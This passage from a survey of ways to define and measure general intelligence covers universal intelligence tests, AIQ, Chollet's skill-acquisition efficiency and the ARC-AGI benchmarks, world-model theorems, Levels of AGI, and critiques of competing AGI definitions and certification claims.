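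*Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, proposes an interactive "anytime intelligence test". It is meant to work for any animal, person or machine, however slow or fast, and to give a rough score whenever the examiner stops it, with a better estimate the longer it runs. The test starts with very simple environments and short sessions. The next environment is more complex if the test-taker earns a high reward and simpler if it does badly, so the examiner spends little time on problems that are trivial or hopeless for that test-taker.

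Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also restricted the test to environments where random behaviour earns zero on average and the agent's actions can always affect its later rewards. The second condition excludes "heaven" and "hell" situations, where nothing the agent does matters any more. This makes the test more efficient, but the test then doesn't measure whether an agent can avoid permanent mistakes.

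In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple learning algorithm interactive tests with three, six or nine states, in which the rewarding and punishing states kept changing. People did no better than the algorithm, which kept a table of how good each action had been in each state. This could mean that people are less general than they think, or that the tests favoured the algorithm. Legg and Veness, who described the tests in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected the second explanation, because the environments had simple random patterns that suit algorithms better than people.

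### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Shane Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to universal intelligence with their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, such as "add one" and "move right". They added a ninth that writes a random symbol. The test works as follows:

1. Pick instructions at random until a symbol that ends the program comes up.
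2. Discard the program if it has no instruction for reading the agent's actions or none for producing output.
3. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of steps. At each step, the program reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, then an observation. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond.
4. Run the program again with positive and negative rewards swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.
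5. Average the agent's rewards over both runs, and then over all the sampled programs.

The test needs no separate weights for simplicity, because a given short program comes up more often than a given long one. Almost 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness generated had ten symbols or fewer. They found the environments uninteresting when programs had fewer than five symbols, but many environments from 30-symbol programs looked incomprehensible to them.

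The table lists the agents they tested from lowest to highest score, when each had 100,000 steps to learn an environment.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | With equal probabilities |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns a value for each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards |
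| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |

This is the order Legg and Veness expected. With less time to learn, every learning agent scored lower and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking, though the order of the others did not change. Its model is powerful but slow to learn, so the ranking depends on how long the test lasts. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per step consistently raised its score.

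Legg and Veness tested how much the choice of reference machine mattered by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order of rewards and observations, and allowing more computing time. The overall results stayed the same, but these machines were all versions of BF, and Legg and Veness expected larger changes to matter. A machine that resembled Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments with list-like structure, and designers could raise an agent's score fastest by making it good at those. Legg and Veness thought the best complex machine would resemble the real world, so that problems came up about as often in the test as in life, but such a machine would be much harder to build.

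### Skill that shows little intelligence

AIQ measures how well an agent performs over many environments, but not how much of that performance its designers built in. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because designers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagined a table that stores the right response to every situation in its training data and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game, although it can hardly generalize.

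OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of over 100. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. In a person, the same skill at the game is good evidence of intelligence, because a person must have learned it from far less practice.

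Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. He measured the ingredients as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves a task well enough:

- **P (priors)** is the share that the system already has before training.
- **E (experience)** is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up over all the steps.
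- **G (generalization difficulty)** is the share that someone would still lack if he had the system as it was before training and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Leaving aside some details, a task then adds the following to the system's score:

value of the skill × expected value of G / (P + E)

The score is an average over all the tasks in the range. A course of training that fails to produce the required skill adds nothing to the expected value.

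Suppose the shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long, G is 0.5, and two learners each start with 100 relevant bits. The first remembers everything and needs 900 more. The second keeps forgetting and has to relearn the same information, so it needs 1,900 more. The first scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5/(0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. They end up equally skilled, but the first is twice as intelligent by this measure. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero because G would be zero. A system whose training covered every situation in the evaluation would also score zero if the simplest perfect program for its training also solved the evaluation.

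This measure gives less weight to simplicity than universal intelligence does. In Chollet's example, a learner sees the number −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits both is to label positive numbers "true" and negative numbers "false". If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore fail on new ones. This doesn't refute Occam's razor in general, because the simple rule would have been correct if the label had been "false".

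Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity. As a practical substitute, Chollet suggested comparing only systems with similar priors on the same tasks, and counting how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. Efficiency may also be only one part of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it.

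### Why Chollet limited the range to human tasks

Chollet called the goal of artificial general intelligence in an absolute sense "conceptually unsound". His first reason was the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no method is better than another when all problems count equally. Any measure therefore needs a range of tasks and a judgement of how much each should count.

He also argued that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when looking for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. He compared this to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb mountains but does not prepare anyone for the surface of Venus.

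These arguments support Chollet's claim that a measure needs a chosen range of tasks, much as universal intelligence needs a chosen reference machine. They don't show that the tasks have to be human ones. Chollet argued for human tasks mainly on the practical ground that researchers can't currently assess any others meaningfully. He allowed that other kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable.

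### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his definition into a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the most common shape. The test-taker sees a new first grid and must produce its matching second grid exactly, within three attempts.

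To control for experience, Chollet made every task different and kept 200 of the 1,000 private, so that developers couldn't prepare for them. To control for priors, he avoided language and learned symbols, and relied on four kinds of knowledge that psychologists think infants have:

- objects that hold together and persist
- agents that pursue goals
- small numbers
- basic geometry

At least one of three people with high IQs solved each task. In 2019, Chollet knew of no machine-learning method that could make meaningful progress on the test.

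Progress came mostly after 2023. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2024 contest, which limited computing resources, solved 55.5% of the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did remarkably well in private testing shortly afterwards. The winner of the 2025 contest, which also limited computing resources, scored 24% on a harder set of grid puzzles introduced in that paper.

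The third version replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a sequence of actions. This adds the exploration that the C-test lacks. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, not only on how many games it solves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests, had described this measure in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) as a way to compare the learning efficiency of people and machines. People can solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

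#### How to interpret a score

A language model's score on such games can depend on the test software as well as on the model. This software, often called a harness, passes each game state to the model and the model's actions back to the game. It can also affect how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. A long game can produce more text than a model can use at once, so some of it has to be shortened or dropped.

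In the theory, an agent is its policy. Here the policy comes from the model and the harness together, so one model with two different harnesses counts as two agents. If one harness keeps a summary of everything the player has tried and the other keeps only the last few moves, the first agent could score much higher, even though the games and the model are the same. Comparing two models fairly therefore requires using the same harness for both.

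Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system can learn to solve arbitrary problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself warned in 2019 that nobody had established whether success on ARC predicts success elsewhere.

The scores also measure only part of his definition. Counting actions measures how efficiently a system learns during a game, but not how much relevant knowledge it brought from training. Developers can't practise on the private games, but they can train a model on similar ones. Higher scores alone therefore don't show whether a system learns better, had more relevant training, or both.

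### What a competent agent must know about its world

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to learn how each game works. Similarly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve enough different goals must have a world model, whether or not its designers gave it one. By a world model they mean estimates of the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. People also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

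Their agent receives a goal instead of a reward. The simplest goals are to reach some state, or to take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several of these in order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a sequence of steps or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

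The agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability that any policy could achieve

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The condition applies only to results, so the agent could work in any way internally.

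The theorem states that someone who knows only the agent's policy can estimate the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for a transition with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

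Even an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model in its policy if it can handle very long goals.

#### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a method for recovering the model. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the door closes again before the next pull. An observer who doesn't know the 70% figure can find it by giving the agent goals like this one:

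1. The agent will pull the lever ten times. Before it starts, it must press a left or right button to choose between two outcomes.
2. If it presses left, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times. If it presses right, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.
3. The observer starts with r = 0 and raises it by one each time, noting which button the agent presses first.

At r = 6, the right button gives a 65% chance of success, so the best agent presses it. At r = 7, the left button gives a 62% chance, so the agent switches. The observer divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

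An imperfect agent can switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.5, it may press either button at r = 6 or r = 7, because the worse choice still has more than half the chance of the better one. At r = 5 or r = 8 the odds are too unequal for this, so its switching point still gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents did not meet the competence condition, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

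The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To reach a state at the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. It can choose the best action for every such goal without knowing how likely any action is to work, so we can't infer useful limits on those probabilities from its policy.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees them all, that the probabilities never change and that every state stays reachable from every other, which excludes traps. The agent is general in the goals it can pursue, but only in one environment, whereas Lattimore and Hutter wanted an agent that could learn in any environment. An agent that met every goal in a 20-state maze would satisfy the theorem but might be useless elsewhere.

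The theorem also applies only to agents that can pursue many goals. AIQI, the model-free agent discussed earlier, maximizes one fixed reward, so the theorem doesn't show that its policy contains a full model. Richens and colleagues proved only that the information is in the policy, and an agent might not use it to plan.

The error can also exceed the probability of a rare event. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, it can be as large as 0.005 for a transition with a probability of 0.001. An agent can therefore meet the condition while its policy provides almost no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident, which may be what its designers most want to predict.

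In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments whose state is partly hidden. For random agents, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the left and right buttons would always have at least half the best chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the lever. Cifuentes also showed that a non-random agent needs to be competent only at goals with at most two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals the theorem requires.

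Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states has a strange consequence. Even if all states look identical, so that the agent never finds out where it is, its policy must still reveal the probabilities of moving between them, because the goals refer to the hidden states themselves. The agent can wander at random until it has met the goal, without ever noticing that it has, but it must know the odds to choose the right button at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since wandering at random would not be good enough.

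## Human-level competence, universal competence or specialization

Researchers disagree about what range of tasks a test of general ability should cover. Some take human abilities as the standard, and others take all computable environments. Still others think AI research should stop aiming at generality.

Whether an AI counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition chosen. For example, a hypothetical AI clerk might do legal research, accounting and programming better than most professionals but be unable to learn anything on the job. If its employer taught it the firm's filing system on Monday, it would have forgotten it all by Tuesday.

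### The range of human abilities

The main reason to use people as the standard is that they are the only known example of general intelligence. Psychologists also have a century of experience testing them.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that rates an AI system by its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached the virtuoso level at one narrow task. The general systems of around 2024 were only "emerging", the level below competent.

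This scheme has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The clerk does not meet this condition, so it is classed as narrow, like AlphaGo, even though it has mastered several professions. The 2024 paper adds a middle category, "broad", for systems that handle a varied set of tasks across several domains, and this category fits the clerk much better.

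One could still argue that the clerk qualifies as general. It can use the new filing system for the rest of Monday, and the phrase "learning new skills" doesn't specify how long a skill has to last. A standard test would settle such questions, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of tests would need but didn't supply a usable one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their scheme, argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI systems reliably with people. It proposes starting from a list of important human abilities that an AGI should match.

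Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already built a test from such a list in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities, and weighted each at 10%, so a total score of 100% means AGI.

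| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability combines several narrower ones. GPT-4, for example, got full marks in four of the five branches of general knowledge and no marks in the fifth, culture, which gave it 80% for that ability and 8 points towards the total. Both models are now old, so these totals don't describe the best current systems.

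If the clerk were perfect at everything except storing long-term memories, it would score 90%, so it wouldn't be an AGI by this definition. The same rule would exclude Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on intelligence tests. Few people would say he had stopped being intelligent. But he could not have learned a new profession, and an agent that is supposed to learn arbitrary tasks needs the ability he had lost.

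The clerk's 90% is also misleading because it makes the clerk look nearly finished, although its one weakness affects every job that lasts longer than a day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because strong abilities can make up for missing ones. Gaps lower a geometric mean much more, because it multiplies the scores together before taking a root. GPT-4 scores 80% for general knowledge, but its geometric mean is about 6%, even with zeros replaced by a tiny positive number to keep the mean from being zero. The paper's own measure combines a range of averages, some of which penalize gaps more than others, and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

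The geometric mean replaces one distortion with another. If GPT-4 had scored 1% in culture instead of 0%, its geometric mean for general knowledge would have risen from 6% to about 40%, though the difference in its abilities would have been barely noticeable. The full list of ten scores is more informative than any average of them.

A test that works for people may measure something different in a machine. Someone who can recite 100 random digits after hearing them once has an exceptional memory, but a simple recording device can do the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the long history of testing people shows that examiners can apply the tests consistently, but does not show that the results mean the same thing for an AI system.

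### A scale that continues beyond people

*From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as performance at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to "competent" in *Levels of AGI*. The paper treats AGI as one point on a much longer scale, with artificial superintelligence (ASI) far above it. The scale measures universal intelligence, so AIXI is at the top and real systems can only approach it.

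A scale that extends past the human level is useful because machine abilities are unlikely to stop improving once they reach it. If two systems both outperformed every person at every task, a scale based only on comparison with humans would rank them equally, even if one were far more capable.

Human performance also improves with technology. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. *From AGI to ASI* therefore measures AGI against the abilities of individuals today. It compares ASI with a hypothetical organization of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. A system that only matched human experts in every field would fall between AGI and ASI.

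Comparing a trained language model directly with AIXI would be unfair, because AIXI is a method of learning and starts with only its prior. The paper recommends comparing AIXI with the model's design and training method instead, or giving AIXI the same training data as the model. It also recommends scoring a system over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning.

Scoring agents over their lifetimes puts the clerk at a large disadvantage. Suppose the clerk handles 70% of a new employer's cases correctly and never improves, while a trainee starts at 40% and gains one percentage point a day until it reaches 95%. The clerk does better over the first month, but after about two months the trainee has more correct cases in total, and it averages 91% over the first year. In theory, though, even universal intelligence doesn't require learning, since a large enough lookup table can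 score almost as high as AIXI.

This scale's weakness is its dependence on the reference machine. *From AGI to ASI* concedes that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. One could restrict the range to tasks of present or future human interest, but strictly excluding everything else would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The paper avoids these difficulties by not using the score literally. The scale makes precise the idea that intelligence can exceed the human level, but nobody can use it to calculate where a person, the clerk or any current system falls.

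### The case against aiming at generality

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence isn't general and that AI research needs a different goal. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) had already recommended giving up AGI as the field's guiding aim.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, evolution adapted people to the tasks that mattered for their survival, and people overestimate their own generality because they can't see what they are missing. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers can easily beat him, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. This shows that people play chess much worse than computers can, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of things. Evolution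 didn't prepare anyone for chess, yet Carlsen learned it well enough to beat the best human players.

#### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, had already made this argument in public. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that, like a Turing machine, a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

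Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, and argue that even if they were, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

This counting argument doesn't show how many structured problems people can learn to solve, which is what matters. A grid of 300 black or white squares can show more pictures than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a rule that sorted those pictures into two groups without any pattern would need a separate entry for each one. No brain or computer could store such a rule, and Lattimore and Hutter dismissed problems without structure as uninteresting.

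Hassabis's claim is too strong if taken literally. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any program by hand, but following a given program is much easier than discovering which program generates the data one observes. If brains work by computable rules, Putnam's argument applies to them too, so for every brain there is some computable sequence that it would never learn to predict, however long it lived.

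LeCun and Hassabis therefore disagree less than their language suggests. LeCun is right that people are not universal learners, but a learner can still be general without being universal, as Hassabis argues. The remaining question is how wide a range of abilities a learner needs to count as general.

#### Three criteria for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues judge definitions of AGI by three criteria:

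1. The goal must be achievable in principle.
2. If a definition claims generality, whatever it describes must really be general.
3. There must be a clear way to measure progress.

They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because it covers all computable environments. They reject Hendrycks's and Chollet's definitions as inconsistent because both use people as the standard of comparison, and people aren't truly general. They reject OpenAI's definition, a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because an evaluator would have to keep adding tests forever. Their table of failures lists OpenAI's definition twice, once mistakenly under Morris's name, and gives a different reason for rejecting it each time.

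No definition of general intelligence can meet both of the first two criteria, because the first rules out any definition that covers everything and the second rules out any that covers less. Yet people often use "general" for something less than universal. For example, they call a hospital general even though it treats only humans.

Their argument for infeasibility is that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each one. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but those apply only if no kind of problem is more likely than another. The energy argument works against a system that must master every task in advance, but not against one that learns each task when it comes up, because it will only ever meet finitely many.

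#### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Their alternative goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. The clerk fails completely by this standard because it doesn't learn.

Their strongest argument concerns limited resources. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded because its designers concentrated on one problem. Training one model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They make an exception for a system that sends each task to the right specialized part. Such a system could do both jobs well, and people would reasonably call it general.

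SAI is also close to the goal Lattimore and Hutter started from. An agent that can quickly learn any useful task is a general learner, even if it then specializes. The main difference is that SAI concerns "useful" tasks rather than "interesting" ones, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "useful".

Their definition also has trouble with their own criteria. An SAI would have to outperform people at tic-tac-toe, but a careful adult never loses, so nobody can do better. Its speed of learning is also hard to measure. Suppose one system needs 10 hours to learn a language and 100 to learn bookkeeping, while another needs the reverse. Which one adapts faster depends on how often each kind of task comes up.

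### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) turns this dependence into a formal theory, in which calling an agent an AGI is meaningless without specifying a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of time and other resources. The agent must also satisfy nine axioms. One, breadth, requires it to pass at least a fixed share of the tasks drawn from the distribution. Others require it to adapt quickly, benefit from earlier tasks, withstand small changes to a task and judge its own chances of success accurately.

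The human, universal and useful ranges are all choices of this kind. Universal intelligence, for example, weights each environment by its simplicity and sets no limit on resources.

Majumdar first proves that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses two distributions with one task each, and the agent does well on one task and badly on the other. A single task is a strange test of generality, and the proof doesn't check all nine axioms, but the conclusion is plainly right. For example, the clerk would pass a test of office tasks that each take less than a day and fail a test of long apprenticeships.

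The next claim, that no agent can be general under every distribution, rests on a theorem that an agent's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. An agent that passed every task in the family would therefore pass under every distribution, so the claim holds only for agents that fail at least one task. In any rich family of tasks, that probably includes every real agent.

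#### Whether small changes destroy generality

Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's generality. But the proof requires a change larger than the share of failures that the breadth axiom allows. Suppose an agent may fail 10% of its tasks and currently fails 2%. If the probability of any set of tasks changes by no more than 8 percentage points, the agent will fail at most 10% and still count as general. Only an agent already at the limit can stop counting as general after a tiny change.

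The theorem about robustness has a similar mistake. It assumes that an agent breaks the rule if a disturbance harms any share of tasks, which is true only if the rule allows no exceptions. If the rule allows the agent to do worse on 5% of tasks, the agent can still satisfy it when a disturbance harms 1%.

The theorem about transfer is sound, but Majumdar draws the wrong conclusion from it. An agent trains on n tasks from the distribution and then faces new ones from the same distribution. On average, the difference between its score on the practice tasks and its score on new ones is at most

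√(2I/n)

Here I is how much information the trained agent retains about its particular practice tasks, measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits. If I is 50 and the agent trained on 10,000 tasks, the difference is at most 0.1. The less an agent retains about these tasks, the better its practice score predicts its future performance. Majumdar concludes the reverse, that practice results are unreliable when I is small.

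#### Whether anyone can certify an AGI

Majumdar also presents a theorem that no finite set of observations can reliably settle whether an agent is an AGI if the distribution of tasks is unknown. The proof compares a distribution on which the agent passes with one on which it fails more than the permitted share of tasks. But these two are easy to tell apart. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the agent fails none of the tasks in the first distribution and 11% of those in the second. A sample of 100 tasks from the second will almost certainly include a failure.

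The theorem's conclusion is roughly right only near the limit. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 10.1% one takes about a million tasks if the examiner wants at most a 5% chance of error either way. This is ordinary sampling uncertainty, which also affects driving tests and opinion polls.

Majumdar concludes that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide in general whether other programs have a given property of behaviour. But Rice's theorem is about programs that might run forever, and Majumdar's agents have a limited budget, so an examiner can run them. With 10,000 tasks and a limit of one hour each, the breadth test takes at most 10,000 hours. If the family of tasks is infinite, the examiner can estimate an agent's success rate as accurately as desired from a large enough sample, and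 only agents exactly at the pass mark remain in doubt.

From this result, Majumdar concludes that AI systems can't improve themselves repeatedly by certifying that each new version is an AGI. But a system could test its successor on a sample of tasks, as any human examiner would, without proving anything about every possible agent. The greater difficulty is practical, because the successor may later face tasks that differ from those in the test.

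A claim about AGI still has to state the range of tasks it covers. Majumdar is right that predicting a date for AGI means little if the forecaster doesn't define it. A forecast of when a model will score 100% on Hendrycks's test is meaningful, whether or not that test measures general intelligence.

### Judging claims that AGI has arrived

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a framework for comparing definitions of AGI when a public decision depends on whether it exists. It rates each definition high, partial or low on five criteria and doesn't combine the ratings into a total. The last column of the table gives the verdict on systems from 2024 and 2025.

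| Definition | Usable test | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time | Did those systems qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Better than people at most paid work (OpenAI) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence about jobs |
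| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Chollet's efficiency at learning skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The framework is most useful for finding hidden changes of definition. People sometimes argue that AGI has arrived because AI systems beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. They take the standard of comparison from definitions like Hendrycks's but drop the requirement to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. The clerk would easily pass this weaker test, and anyone using it could always leave out the tasks the clerk can't do.

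Universal intelligence and SAI aren't in the table, but both have weaknesses by the same criteria. Universal intelligence requires more breadth than any definition in the table, but nobody can calculate the score, and there is no threshold above which an agent counts as general. SAI also requires breadth, but its definition doesn't specify whether the system must choose its own goals, or whether "humans" means an average person or the best specialist.

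One person chose the definitions and assigned all the ratings, and nobody has yet checked whether other evaluators would agree. The ratings measure how well a definition works as a public standard, not whether it captures what intelligence is. A forecaster or a safety regulator might reasonably weigh the criteria differently. For example, a regulator might prefer a definition that gives early warnings, even if some are false alarms.

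The framework adds questions about who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules. These questions matter because a contract or law can depend on whether a system counts as an AGI. If a contract gave a company new rights once it had built an AGI, and the company also chose the tasks and marked the results, its claim to have built one would deserve little trust even if its definition rated high on all five criteria.
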